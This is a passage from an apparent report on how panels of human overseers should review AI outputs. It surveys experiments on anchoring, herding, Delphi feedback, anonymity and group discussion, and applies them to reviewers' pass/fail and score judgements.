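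This is a drawback of blind-first procedures, but an overseer can't avoid it by reading colleagues' notes early, because overseers, unlike the blindfolded students, have to read the AI's answer before they can check anything. In a second experiment, nobody recorded a first estimate, but one group knew which food they were judging. Their average error was 76.0 calories, almost the same as the 76.2 for students who had recorded one. Knowing the question seems to be enough to make people favour their own view.

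The comparison also suggests that writing down a first estimate did little for the students' own final accuracy. The estimate was useful because someone else could average it with the five others, and that simple average was off by only 55 calories. Early exposure may have done less harm here than in the discussions because the students saw several scattered numbers, while someone in a discussion may hear only one. The students saw no reasons for the estimates, so the experiments don't show whether people also cling to their own view after reading a good argument against it.

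### Who speaks first in peer review

Herding means following what others do instead of acting on one's own information. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, looked for it at ICML, a large machine learning conference. They chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had divided their reviewers. For 755 of these, chosen at random, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and then the most critical one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

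The requests had a large effect on who spoke first. On a six-point scale, the reviewers who opened the discussions had given the papers an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If reviewers follow the first speaker, the conference should have accepted more of the first group. It accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Reviewers' scores changed by the same average amount in both groups, 0.01 points.

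This is strong evidence against a large effect of speaking order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance runs from eight percentage points lower to one point higher when the favourable reviewer was chosen to speak first. However, the chosen reviewer opened only 53% to 59% of the discussions, so the effect of actually speaking first could be somewhat larger than the interval suggests.

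The trial did not test early exposure, because every reviewer had already submitted an independent review. Reviewers could then read each other's scores and reasons before the discussion started. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have anchored on their own first opinions, which would have reduced the opening speaker's influence. In their abstract for the Peer Review Congress, they conclude that peer review needs no specific measures against herding. That conclusion is reasonable for a conference that already collects independent reviews, but it is not a reason to stop collecting them.

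Earlier laboratory studies found that the first person to propose an answer had an outsized influence on the group. One of them, Weisband (1992), found that this influence was much smaller when the experimenter picked that person at random. Some of the apparent effect of speaking first may therefore come from the kind of person who volunteers to go first.

Even without herding, the ICML reviewers converged. The standard deviation of their scores on a paper fell by about 0.2 points from 1.1, while the mean barely moved. The trial had no independent measure of a paper's quality, so we can't tell whether the decisions improved. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) on reviews of hospital care, in which discussion made paired reviewers agree more with each other but not with reviewers from other pairs. If the pairs had been converging on the right answer, agreement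 between pairs should have risen too.

### Can a note direct attention to the right place?

The best argument for letting reviewers read a colleague's note first is that they can't check everything equally well, and the note helps them decide where to look. Reviewing a twelve-page answer from scratch could take hours, while checking whether a theorem the colleague flagged on page nine applies might take minutes.

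Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this with 85 software developers, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each developer reviewed a code change, and some saw an existing comment that pointed out a bug. The code contained two more bugs, one of the same type and one of a different type. Spadini and colleagues expected the comment to help developers find the similar bug and distract them from the different one.

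Spadini and colleagues found that seeing a colleague's comment made a difference for only one of the four bugs they studied. Developers don't normally check whether a function can handle a missing value, and those who saw a comment about this were much more likely to find another case of it. Comments about a type of bug that developers usually look for anyway had no detectable effect. Neither kind of comment made developers detectably worse at finding the other type of bug, although confirmation bias or reduced effort would predict this. The researchers conclude that comments act as "positive reminders", and that visible comments may work better than separate reviews.

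Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing rationales alone. A comment about a bug gives a reason the reader can check, although it also hints at a verdict. The result supports sharing notes like the one about page nine early, provided they are correct. The comments described real bugs, so the experiment doesn't show how many developers would have accepted a false comment. With only 85 participants, it could also have missed a modest loss of attention elsewhere.

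Reviewers should also be wary of assuming that a heavily annotated passage has been checked well. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that files near the top of a code change attract more comments but are also disproportionately associated with bugs that reviewers missed. Many comments concern style or ask for clarification, and difficult code may have more of both comments and bugs. A colleague's notes show where that person's attention went, and the remaining errors may be elsewhere.

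The pathology trials can't show whether seeing a colleague's rationale is safer than seeing only the verdict, because participants saw no reasons. A rationale might weaken anchoring by giving people something to check, or strengthen it by making a wrong verdict more persuasive. Graeber and colleagues' financial experiment can't settle this either, because its listeners had already given their own answers. To separate the effects, an experimenter would have to assign overseers to see a colleague's verdict, the rationale, both or neither before making their own first judgment, and include some rationales that are wrong.

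Early exposure saves time but can make the review less thorough. If four reviewers go straight to page nine and stop there, the panel loses four separate searches of the other pages. The organiser could get some of the same benefit by reminding all five reviewers to check that each cited theorem's conditions hold, without telling them that anyone had found a problem.

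## What did Delphi experiments find when reasons were fed back?

Delphi participants answer alone first, so experiments on the method show how reasons affect people who already have a view. Reasons made no measurable difference in some experiments and seemed to help in others. The clearest improvement came when experimenters gave people a relevant fact instead of another participant's argument.

### RAND's almanac questions

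Dalkey's team at RAND ran 11 experiments, starting in the spring of 1968, with paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. A typical group had about 15 members and answered 20 questions, such as how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. Nobody could look anything up. Between rounds, participants normally saw the group's median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.

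After this feedback, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further from it on 51, and did not change on 80. So 64% of the medians that moved got better, and Dalkey calculated that chance alone would produce such a lopsided split less than 1% of the time. In each of the 11 groups, at least as many answers got better as got worse, but most of the improvements were small. Dalkey attributes part of the gain to people who kept their first answers. They had tended to be more accurate than the people who changed, so when the others moved towards the middle, the group's average usually moved towards the truth.

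To test whether people improve just by thinking again, Dalkey had two groups answer a second time without feedback. One group waited 24 hours, and nine of its 20 medians improved while nine got worse. The other waited half an hour, and four improved while seven got worse. Dalkey concluded that the improvement came from feedback, but the evidence is thin. When both groups then received the usual feedback before a third round, one improved on nine questions and got worse on five, but the other improved on six and got worse on six.

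Dalkey tried adding reasons in two experiments. In one, ten graduate students worked in two groups of five and gave reasons in some of the four rounds. Their answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that. No comparison group worked without reasons, so the reasons may not have caused the decline.

In the other experiment, one group's participants had to explain their second-round answers if these fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers. Before the third round, the experimenters sent the whole group a summary of these explanations, along with the new median and quartiles. A comparison group also went through three rounds, but its members wrote their reasons only in the last one and did not see each other's.

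Between the second and third rounds, the group that read reasons improved on four questions and got worse on eight. The comparison group also improved on four, but 15 of its 20 medians did not change. Dalkey wrote that one could say "unequivocally" that the reasons had not increased accuracy. That is fair for these 20 questions, but they are too few to show that reasons don't help in general. If each change was equally likely to be for better or worse, 12 changes would split eight to four or more unevenly about 39% of the time.

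The choice of who had to explain their answers may also have mattered. Participants read arguments for unusually high and low answers but none for answers in the middle, and the students who wrote the arguments did not know the correct answers either.

Dalkey also tried a more indirect way to get people to consider relevant information. Participants answered two related questions with each main one, then saw the group's median and quartiles for all three. In one experiment, groups with the related questions improved on nine main questions and got worse on five, while groups without them improved on six and got worse on three. In another, the related questions seemed to make the results slightly worse.

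### A fact instead of an opinion

Dalkey suspected that "piling opinion on opinion" would soon stop being useful, but thought this might not apply to hard information. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) tested the idea. Two groups answered 20 general-information questions, received feedback and could then revise their answers. When the feedback added a relevant fact to the usual median and quartiles, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount and people changed more of their answers. For a question about how many Texans voted for Kennedy in 1960, the fact might be the state's population that year.

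Dalkey and colleagues also tried telling each participant their answer's percentile rank in the group. Dalkey had proposed this because a published median gives people a target to move towards, whether or not it is right. Percentile feedback did no better than the median and quartiles, so the benefit of the added fact did not come simply from giving people something different to read.

Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, give the size of the effect over 80 questions. They measured a group's error as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of its median divided by the true answer:

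error = |ln(median / truth)|

On this measure, an answer that is double the true value is as bad as one that is half of it. An error of 0 is a perfect answer, and an error of 0.69 means the group was wrong by a factor of two. The last two columns of the table convert the average errors into such factors.

| | Error, first round | Error, second round | Wrong by a factor of, first round | Wrong by a factor of, second round |
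|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual feedback only | 1.20 | 1.14 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Usual feedback and a relevant fact | 1.28 | 0.81 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Adding a relevant fact to the usual feedback cut the average error by 37%, while the usual feedback alone cut it by 5%. No other form of feedback in RAND's figures reduced error nearly as much. But the experimenters knew the right answers and chose the facts themselves, so every fact was true and relevant. A panel that relies on its own members for facts may get some that are false or irrelevant.

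### Later experiments with reasons

Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, asked people to forecast economic and political events, whereas RAND had used questions with answers in reference books. People then answered again after receiving no feedback, statistics about the group's answers, or other people's reasons. Accuracy rose in all three conditions, though apparently through different processes.

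Because forecasters improved even without feedback, those who improve after reading each other's reasons might have improved about as much by simply reconsidering. An organiser who compares only first and revised verdicts can't tell how much the reasons contributed. Measuring that would require some overseers to reconsider their verdicts without seeing any reasons.

Other results support sharing reasons. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014), cite an experiment by Best (1974) in which a Delphi group that received both statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that received only statistics. They also report that Rowe, Wright and McColl, in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005), found more improvement with either statistics or arguments than with no feedback. This second result supports feedback in general but doesn't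 show that arguments work better than statistics.

Lorenz and others (2011) had found no benefit from showing people each other's estimates. Gürçay and colleagues suspected that the participants had needed reasons as well as numbers, so they ran their own experiment. Undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions on subjects such as the US divorce rate and the height of the tallest building. Some worked alone and answered each question twice. Others made a first estimate alone, discussed the question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then made a second estimate individually. During the discussion they could see everyone's first estimate and confidence. Each condition had 92 to 96 participants.

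People who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question, while those who discussed their estimates improved significantly on 12 of the 16, whether they were paid for their own accuracy or the group's. In the groups paid for individual accuracy, the typical error on the Earth's circumference fell from about 20,500 miles to 7,100 after discussion, but the typical error on the percentage of Americans who had a pet rose from 23 points to 25.

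The participants saw numbers, confidence ratings and reasons together, so the experiment can't show how much the reasons contributed. These results also concern the errors of individuals, which can shrink without any improvement in the group's answer. The model that Gürçay and colleagues propose shows how:

second estimate = (c/n) × own first estimate + (1 − c/n) × group's median

Here n is the size of the group and c is the number of other members the person expects to outperform. In a group of ten, someone who expects to outperform seven others gives their own estimate a weight of 70%. If that estimate was 30 and the group's median was 50, they would move to 36. Everyone in the model moves towards the median, but nobody crosses it, so the median doesn't change.

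### When the majority always disagrees

Bolger and colleagues found much less willingness to change. They used simulated groups because real ones require so many people. By their estimate, properly comparing real groups of five with groups of nine would take 840 participants, since each group counts as a single observation. One person reading answers that the experimenters collected earlier can stand in for a whole group, so the same comparison needs only 120.

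Thirty people first answered ten yes/no questions about the near future, including whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and gave three reasons for each answer. Another 252 people then answered the same questions, giving a reason and a confidence rating for each. After seeing between six and 18 of the earlier answers, each with a rationale, they could revise their own answer, reason and confidence.

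The experimenters always put participants in the minority by showing them twice as many answers that disagreed with theirs as agreed. For example, someone who had answered "yes" might see four people who said "no" and two who said "yes". In some conditions everyone on the same side gave a version of the same rationale, and in others each side gave three different rationales.

Participants changed only about one answer in ten. They changed slightly fewer in simulated groups of ten than in groups of seven, then slightly more again as the groups grew to 19. Having three rationales on each side instead of one did not by itself make people change more often, and people who started out less confident were no more likely to change. Scores on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to take evidence against one's own view seriously, did predict change.

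To find out whether the changes were improvements, Bolger and colleagues calculated each person's net accuracy change over the ten forecasts:

net accuracy change = wrong answers corrected − right answers abandoned

A participant who corrected two answers and abandoned one right answer would score +1. The measure covers all ten questions because a single question allows change in only one direction. For example, someone who starts out right can't improve. The total still depends on the starting point, so a participant who starts with eight right answers can score no higher than +2 but could fall as low as −8. Someone who changed nothing would also get the same score as someone who corrected three answers and spoiled three others, so an organiser using the measure should also report corrected and spoiled answers separately.

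Overall, changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out. Neither the number of answers people saw nor the variety of rationales had a detectable effect on net accuracy. Open-minded participants changed their answers more often but did not become measurably more accurate. On most questions, more people corrected a wrong answer than gave up a right one, but on one question the reverse was true by a wide margin.

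The experiment's design made improvement difficult, so this result is weaker evidence against shared rationales than it seems. On eight of the ten questions, most participants' first answers were right, and on the other two they were evenly split. The simulated majority always disagreed with the participant, so it argued for the wrong answer more often than for the right one. A real panel's majority would have been right on those eight questions.

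The balance between good and bad changes may even be modestly encouraging. Suppose 65% of first answers were right. For corrections to equal losses, people who started out wrong must have switched at almost twice the rate of people who started out right. They may have recognised the better arguments, or those who started out right may have been more reluctant to switch, as in the voting experiment by Becker and colleagues.

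The experiment also did not measure the effect of the rationales themselves, because every participant saw them. A group shown the same two-to-one majority without reasons might have changed even fewer answers, or just as many.

### Why people underweight advice

Bolger and colleagues connect the low rate of change to egocentric discounting, the tendency to give other people's opinions too little weight compared with one's own. This weight is easy to calculate from numerical scores. If a reviewer scores an answer at 40, sees a colleague's 60 and moves to 46, the reviewer has moved 6 of the 20 points toward the colleague's score, a weight of 30%. If the two are equally reliable and make independent errors, the best weight is 50%, which would give a score of 50.

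Pass/fail verdicts make partial changes of mind harder to detect, because a reviewer who gives a colleague's view some weight, but not enough to change the verdict, will record the same verdict as before. The forecasters also had no middle option, but they could have lowered their confidence instead. An organiser who wants to detect partial changes should therefore collect confidence ratings before and after people read the rationales.

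Underweighting need not contradict the pathology trials, in which seeing an earlier diagnosis moved specialists towards it, because the timing was different. The pathologists saw a colleague's diagnosis before giving their own for that reading, whereas the forecasters had already made their own forecasts.

In principle, sharing rationales should help. People know why they hold their own view but often don't know why a colleague disagrees, so they have some excuse for trusting themselves more. Bolger and colleagues cite a study by Von Swol and Sniezek (2005) in which advice was much more persuasive when it came with reasons, and written reasons worked better than spoken ones. But Bolger and colleagues also cite research showing that people judge new information in a way that favours the option they already prefer. A reviewer who has passed an answer may therefore underrate a colleague's objection.

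Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, had proposed two remedies. One was to make panellists more involved and motivated, so that they would give others' views more weight. The other was to collect detailed reasoning, feed it back, and make sure panellists properly evaluated every opinion. The later experiment gave participants a rationale with every answer but did not instruct them to assess it. An oversight panel could require each reviewer to state whether a colleague's objection is correct before giving a revised verdict, which is harder to do without reading the objection.

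### Why the results conflict

One likely explanation is that "reasons" covers very different things. RAND's students had similar general knowledge, and much of what they wrote probably told the others little new. In the model by Srinivasan and colleagues, rationales add nothing when everyone has the same information. An added fact, by contrast, gives a group information that most members lacked. In the University of Pennsylvania experiment, discussion could do the same if one of the eight to ten students in a group happened to know the Earth's circumference.

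The quality of the reasons probably varied too. Bolger and colleagues considered many of the rationales in their simulated groups quite persuasive compared with those that real Delphi panels sometimes produce. They cite an earlier study of Australian rules football forecasts (Bolger and others, 2011) as an example of less persuasive rationales. In that study, the less confident forecasters were more likely to change their minds, which is useful only if they are also the ones who are wrong.

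Persuasiveness is a poor guide to quality when nobody can check the conclusion. A forecaster can give an excellent argument for an event that doesn't happen, and an experiment that scores only the outcome will treat accepting that argument as a mistake. The football study avoided some of this noise by comparing forecasts with the expectations of expert pundits instead of the results, but the pundits may share a mistaken belief.

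Reasons should be most useful when they let a reader verify the answer. A provable answer is not enough if participants never see the proof. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a Delphi-like experiment with multiple-choice questions, some factual and some purely logical, in which participants saw only a summary of the group's answers. The summary substantially influenced participants even on the logical questions, where they could in principle have worked out the answer themselves. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly.

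Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude from a review of the research that a change of mind after a group exchange is most likely to be appropriate when the members are diverse and the group protects minority opinions. Diverse members are more likely to know different things, so their reasons can add more information. RAND asked outliers to explain their answers, which let the group consider minority opinions, but the outliers were students with much the same background as everyone else.

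### How similar is this to checking an AI's answer?

The RAND tasks differ from most AI oversight because participants could use only their memory and general knowledge. Dalkey found that they were most accurate with about 30 seconds per question and slightly less accurate with one or two minutes. Overseers can consult sources, run code or work through a proof, and the professionals who graded work for OpenAI's GDPval took over an hour per comparison. A reason that is useless to someone guessing from memory might save an overseer much of that time.

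Overseers who score outputs from 0 to 100 also can't make errors as large as those at RAND, where answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. As with the pairs studied by Minson, Mueller and Larrick, this leaves less error for an exchange of views to correct. The 89 improvements at RAND are therefore weak evidence that showing overseers each other's scores would make a panel more accurate.

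No reference book lists the chance of a model helping with a serious cyberattack, so a panel estimating that risk is doing something closer to forecasting than to answering almanac questions. Dalkey and Brown tested Delphi on forecasts by asking 151 UCLA students to predict 40 demographic, economic and political quantities between one and six months ahead. Usable answers later became available for 32. After feedback of statistics alone, 35% of the groups' forecasts improved, 11% got worse and 54% stayed the same. Of the forecasts that changed, 76% improved, compared with 60% for almanac questions. For students making fairly simple forecasts, then, statistical feedback worked at least as well when the truth was not yet known. The evidence on adding reasons to such forecasts is less clear.

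Bolger and colleagues' yes/no forecasts resemble pass/fail verdicts in form. If reviewers behave like those forecasters, the lone reviewer who failed the twelve-page answer would probably stick to that verdict after hearing from four colleagues who passed it. The four would probably stick to theirs too if the lone reviewer offered only a general argument. But the forecasters could not check who was right, because the events had not happened yet, whereas the four colleagues can open the cited paper and check whether the theorem on page nine applies.

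The reviewer's note is more like RAND's added fact than the arguments in the other experiments, because it tells the other reviewers something specific and directly relevant to the verdict that they didn't know. But RAND's participants had no reason to doubt a fact that came from the experimenters, and were right to use it. A colleague who has misread the theorem would write a note that looks just as factual, and none of the RAND experiments tested how many people would accept a false fact.

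## Does anonymity prevent false consensus?

A reviewer might accept a mistaken note because a senior colleague wrote it. Delphi studies hide names so that readers judge a note by its content. But the number of colleagues who agree can also sway people, and most Delphi studies still tell every participant how the group answered.

### What hiding names removes

In a meeting, the person who talks most strongly influences the group. Dalkey saw this as one of the main problems with discussion, because there is "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". Rank causes a similar problem, since a junior reviewer with a good objection may still hesitate to contradict the head of the evaluation team.

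Disagreeing can also hurt a reviewer's standing with colleagues. The reviewer who fails the twelve-page answer holds up four colleagues who passed it, and may need their goodwill next week. If reviews are anonymous, that reviewer can object freely, and the others can change their minds without publicly admitting that they missed something. But people who share responsibility anonymously may check less carefully. An organiser can reduce this risk by hiding names from the other reviewers but keeping them on file.

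Typed discussions can be anonymous too. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024) describes a test at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Researchers randomly assigned reviewers to see or not see each other's names while discussing papers on a forum. A survey with 132 responses showed no significant difference on any of its five questions, but the evidence as a whole favoured anonymity. That evidence covered matters such as senior reviewers' influence, politeness and reviewers' preferences. These are good reasons to hide names, but they don't show whether the decisions were right.

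Hiding names does not make everyone equally influential, because people still know their own status. Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019) describes an experiment in which medical school faculty reviewed research proposals independently, then saw made-up scores from anonymous "other reviewers" and could change their own. According to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, women were 13.9% more likely than men to change their scores, while very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than others. People who keep their scores while others change theirs have more influence on the final average, even if nobody knows who they are.

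### Questionnaires against meetings

RAND compared anonymous questionnaires with face-to-face discussion in two experiments. In the first, the two groups of five graduate students from the previous section answered 20 questions. Each group discussed half of the questions in person and answered the other half by questionnaire from separate cubicles. For the discussions, the experimenters picked a leader at random and told the group to list what it knew, estimate the answer in several ways, compare these methods and then agree if possible. The groups agreed on all but one question.

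The questionnaire group's median was more accurate on 13 questions, and the discussion group's answer was more accurate on 7. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 26% of the time, so the result is weak evidence on its own. The groups spent about two and a half hours on every five questions, so lack of time does not explain the discussion group's worse results.

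In the second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and gave a third answer individually. The experimenters had warned them about the usual problems with discussion. The table shows how many of the group's medians improved or worsened.

| | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
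|---|---|---|---|
| After written feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| First answer to last | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Discussion changed more medians than the written feedback did, but it made almost as many worse as better. Discussion may have been at a disadvantage because it came after the feedback, which had already corrected some of the errors.

Dalkey also reports a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Some used the Delphi method, while others used any method they liked and could talk freely. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and less accurate on two. Campbell then asked the teams to meet and agree on answers for four or five of the indices. The Delphi teams' answers got worse in seven of nine cases, while the other teams' answers got better in six of nine. One explanation is that the Delphi teams had less room to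 improve, because their forecasts were already better.

Dalkey concluded that discussion makes a group's estimate worse more often than not. That is a reasonable reading of these results, but they are weak evidence about anonymity itself. RAND's questionnaire groups differed from its discussion groups in three ways: members didn't see who had given an answer, didn't talk, and didn't have to agree. Any of these could explain the difference in accuracy. To isolate anonymity, an experimenter would have to run the same written exchange with and without names, on questions with known answers.

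### The majority stays visible

When four of five reviewers pass an answer, the fifth can still see from an anonymous summary that everyone else disagrees. Dissenters may then choose to give in, even though Delphi never requires it.

In RAND's experiments, many people moved their answers toward the group's median. The further an answer was from the median, the more likely the person was to change it, and the more they tended to change it. An unusually large number of people moved exactly to the nearest quartile, which was just far enough to join the middle half of the group. Dalkey called this influence the "pull of the median".

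Dalkey also found a weaker pull towards the truth. When two people's answers were equally far from the median, the one whose answer was further from the truth tended to move more. He could not explain this, but suggested that participants had relevant knowledge they had not used in their first answers. The feedback may have prompted them to use it.

Because the pull of the median was so much stronger, people's answers converged faster than they improved. Dalkey measured this by comparing each group's error with the spread of its members' answers. In the first round, average error rose in proportion to spread, so close agreement was a sign of accuracy, though a rough one, since the correlation over individual questions was only 0.26. In the second round, groups had larger errors than first-round groups with the same spread, and Dalkey wrote that "too much convergence has occurred".

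Suppose that blind panels whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points miss the right score by 10 on average, and that blind panels with a standard deviation of 8 miss it by 4. One panel starts with a standard deviation of 20 and an error of 10. After its members see each other's scores, both figures fall to 8. The panel has improved, but anyone who estimates its error from the results for blind panels will expect an error of only 4.

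Dalkey also found that when a group's first answer was already very accurate, feedback tended to make it worse. He suggested skipping the second round for such questions if an organiser could identify them. Identifying them is difficult because a narrow spread of first-round answers is only a rough guide to accuracy.

Professionals also move towards the group's answer. In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) asked 346 British clinicians to rate mental health treatments for conditions such as chronic back pain. Sixteen groups met to discuss their ratings, and four took part only by post. Everyone rated in private, saw the distribution of the group's ratings and rated again. For each point between a clinician's first rating and the group's median, the second rating moved about 0.3 points towards the median.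 General practitioners rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, so a group with different members would have moved towards a different answer.

The size of the majority may also determine whether people move toward it or away from it. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios Cerrejón and colleagues, 2021) covers five Delphi studies with 628 mental health experts. The experts decided whether each of a series of categories was relevant, then learned what percentage of the group had said yes. If the figure was 75% or more, agreement grew in the next round. If it was lower, agreement tended to fall. In the crowd classification problem, by contrast, even a narrow majority tends to grow. The Delphi result suggests that a summary showing strong agreement is the most likely to create more of it. However, the experts' questions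 had no known answers, so the studies can't rule out that agreement grew because the majority was right.

Experiments using questions with known answers can show anonymous majorities misleading people. The 52 students in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* answered each question ten times, seeing only how many of the others had chosen each option. They could also answer "I am not sure", and earned more for this than for a wrong answer. About half of those who were unsure at first were right by the end, compared with about a quarter of those who started with a wrong answer. About a tenth of those who started with the right answer no longer gave it. A panel could also offer "not sure" as a verdict, so that undecided reviewers don't add to a majority they have no evidence for.

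### Confidence can reveal status

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of pressure to agree. Under normative pressure, people go along with others to fit in. Under informational pressure, they treat other people's agreement as evidence. Drawing on a review of the social psychology literature, Bolger and Wright argue that both persist in Delphi panels. Anonymity should weaken normative pressure, because nobody can see who dissented. It has much less effect on informational pressure, because four anonymous verdicts look like four pieces of evidence even if all four people relied on the same footnote.

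Bolger and Wright also warn about confidence ratings, which some Delphi studies share along with the answers. A panellist may give a high rating because they are used to being deferred to, not because they know the subject. If other panellists give confident answers more weight, sharing the ratings brings back some of the deference that anonymity was supposed to remove. Bolger and Wright add that consensus can make the final answer less accurate when a minority is right.

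Confidence may also grow when accuracy doesn't. In *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions* (Boje and Murnighan, 1982), 324 undergraduates estimated the answers to four problems over three rounds, in groups of three, seven or eleven. Some groups talked face to face between rounds, while others exchanged written feedback. Averages of estimates from people who had not interacted were somewhat more accurate than the answers from either kind of group. Yet the participants all became more confident, whether they talked or wrote and whatever the size of their group.

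Gürçay and colleagues found no such general rise in the online discussions described in the previous section. When they paid people for the group's accuracy, confidence rose significantly on only two of 16 questions. When they paid people for their own accuracy, it rose on eight, and accuracy improved on six of those. But they measured confidence by asking participants how many members of their group would do worse than them. If all the members become surer of the same answer, they have no reason to give a higher number. To detect shared overconfidence, an organiser should instead ask overseers how likely their verdict is to be right.

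### What happens without the numbers?

If the visible majority is the problem, an organiser could share reasons without saying how many people agreed with them. Meijering and Tobi tested this in a real Delphi study (*The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, 2016). Between the first two rounds, one group of experts received only reasons, while another also received summary statistics.

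Experts in the two groups changed their ratings by similar amounts. In one of the questionnaire's two sections, however, agreement changed differently between the groups, mainly because it fell among experts who saw only rationales. Reading rationales without statistics seems to have changed experts' ratings without bringing them closer together. More experts dropped out of the group that received statistics. Experts said they would prefer both kinds of feedback, though they tended to find the rationales somewhat more useful.

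This is some evidence that seeing numbers, rather than arguments, makes experts converge. It doesn't show that the experts who saw only rationales were more accurate, because nobody knew the right ratings. Lower agreement could mean the experts kept useful disagreements, or that some arguments misled them. If a panel's agreement falls after its members read each other's reasons, the organiser should probably look at the item again rather than assume the exchange failed.

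In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020), Fish, MacLennan and colleagues asked people directly why they had changed their scores. In the study, 967 patients and health professionals completed two rounds of one of three surveys about cancer trials, scoring how important it was to measure outcomes such as side effects. Between rounds they saw how others had scored each outcome, but not why. In all three surveys, more outcomes reached the threshold for consensus in the second round.

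In 23% of the reasons that Fish and colleagues could classify, participants mentioned having had time to reflect, and in 21% they mentioned thinking about an outcome from someone else's point of view. In about two-thirds of this second group, or 14% of the classified reasons, participants said that other people's scores had influenced them. That may be an underestimate, because many participants who changed their scores gave no reason, and specialists in the pathology trial described earlier seemed to be influenced by first opinions even when they denied it.

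Some of this influence was reasonable. Health professionals often said that they had changed their scores because of patients' scores, and patients know better than doctors which side effects are hard to live with. Learning what patients value is a good reason to change a rating of importance, but learning that most others passed an output is a much weaker reason to change a judgement about whether a theorem applies.

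### When talking works better

The best evidence for open discussion comes from an experiment without anonymity. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Participants first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with a minute for each. Finally, they could revise their own answers to all eight.

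The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. When they averaged the agreed answers of four groups (20 people), the error was 49% smaller than for the average of all 1,400 first answers, which people gave before any discussion. On questions that nobody had discussed, revising cut the error by less than 3%, so the improvement did not come from having a second try.

The groups also seem to have done more than average their members' numbers. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules, including taking the median, following the most confident member and ignoring extreme answers. The real groups were more accurate than any of the seven. In a follow-up, 100 students rated several descriptions of what their group had done, and they gave the highest rating, 7.7 out of 10, to "We shared arguments and reasoned together". These ratings rely on memory, but they are consistent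 with the simulations.

Gürçay and colleagues also found that discussion helped. On all 16 questions, the least accurate person in each group changed their estimate more than the others did, and on 12 of them the most accurate person changed less. Dalkey saw a similar pattern among people who kept their first answers, and this is how a group can become more accurate by converging. The groups still didn't use everything they knew, since their second estimate was less accurate than their best member's first estimate.

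Gürçay and colleagues also reanalysed the data of Lorenz and others, who had found no benefit from shared estimates. The reanalysis used different statistical tests and a different measure of error, and found a benefit. Some of the disagreement in this field is therefore about how to measure accuracy rather than what people do.

In one of their results, estimates converged without becoming more accurate. In the groups paid for individual accuracy, discussion slightly increased the typical error on the pet-ownership question, yet the standard deviation of the estimates fell from 18 to 11 points. Anyone who saw only the estimates would have thought the discussion had gone well.

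### Why one discussion helps and another hurts

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In a discussion, one person often has much more influence than the others. This helps if that person's first estimate is on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the chance of this equals the share of the group on that side, which the paper calls φ.

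The five reviewers from earlier scored an answer at 40, 50, 70, 80 and 90, with a mean of 66 and a correct score of 60. Only the two lowest scores are on the same side of the mean as the truth, so φ is 0.4. Suppose that one reviewer dominates and gets 40% of the weight instead of 20%, while the others share the rest equally:

new mean = 0.4 × dominant reviewer's score + 0.6 × mean of the other four

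If the reviewer who gave 50 dominates, the mean falls to 62 and the error shrinks from 6 points to 2. If the reviewer who gave 90 dominates, the mean rises to 72 and the error doubles to 12. Three of the five reviewers would each make the panel less accurate by dominating it.

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát tested this with 4,000 people in groups of 20. Half of the groups chatted online for three minutes, while the other half saw only each other's numbers over several rounds. Overall, the mean improved in 54% of the chat groups and 45% of the others, and neither figure was clearly different from chance. But the chat groups' results depended on where they started:

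| Starting position | Chat groups that improved |
|---|---|
| Most members on the truth's side of the mean | 69% |
| Most members on the other side | 40% |

The starting position made little difference to groups that exchanged only numbers. This could explain why discussion does better in some experiments and Delphi in others, since the result would depend largely on the choice of questions. But an organiser can't calculate φ for a new item without knowing the right answer.

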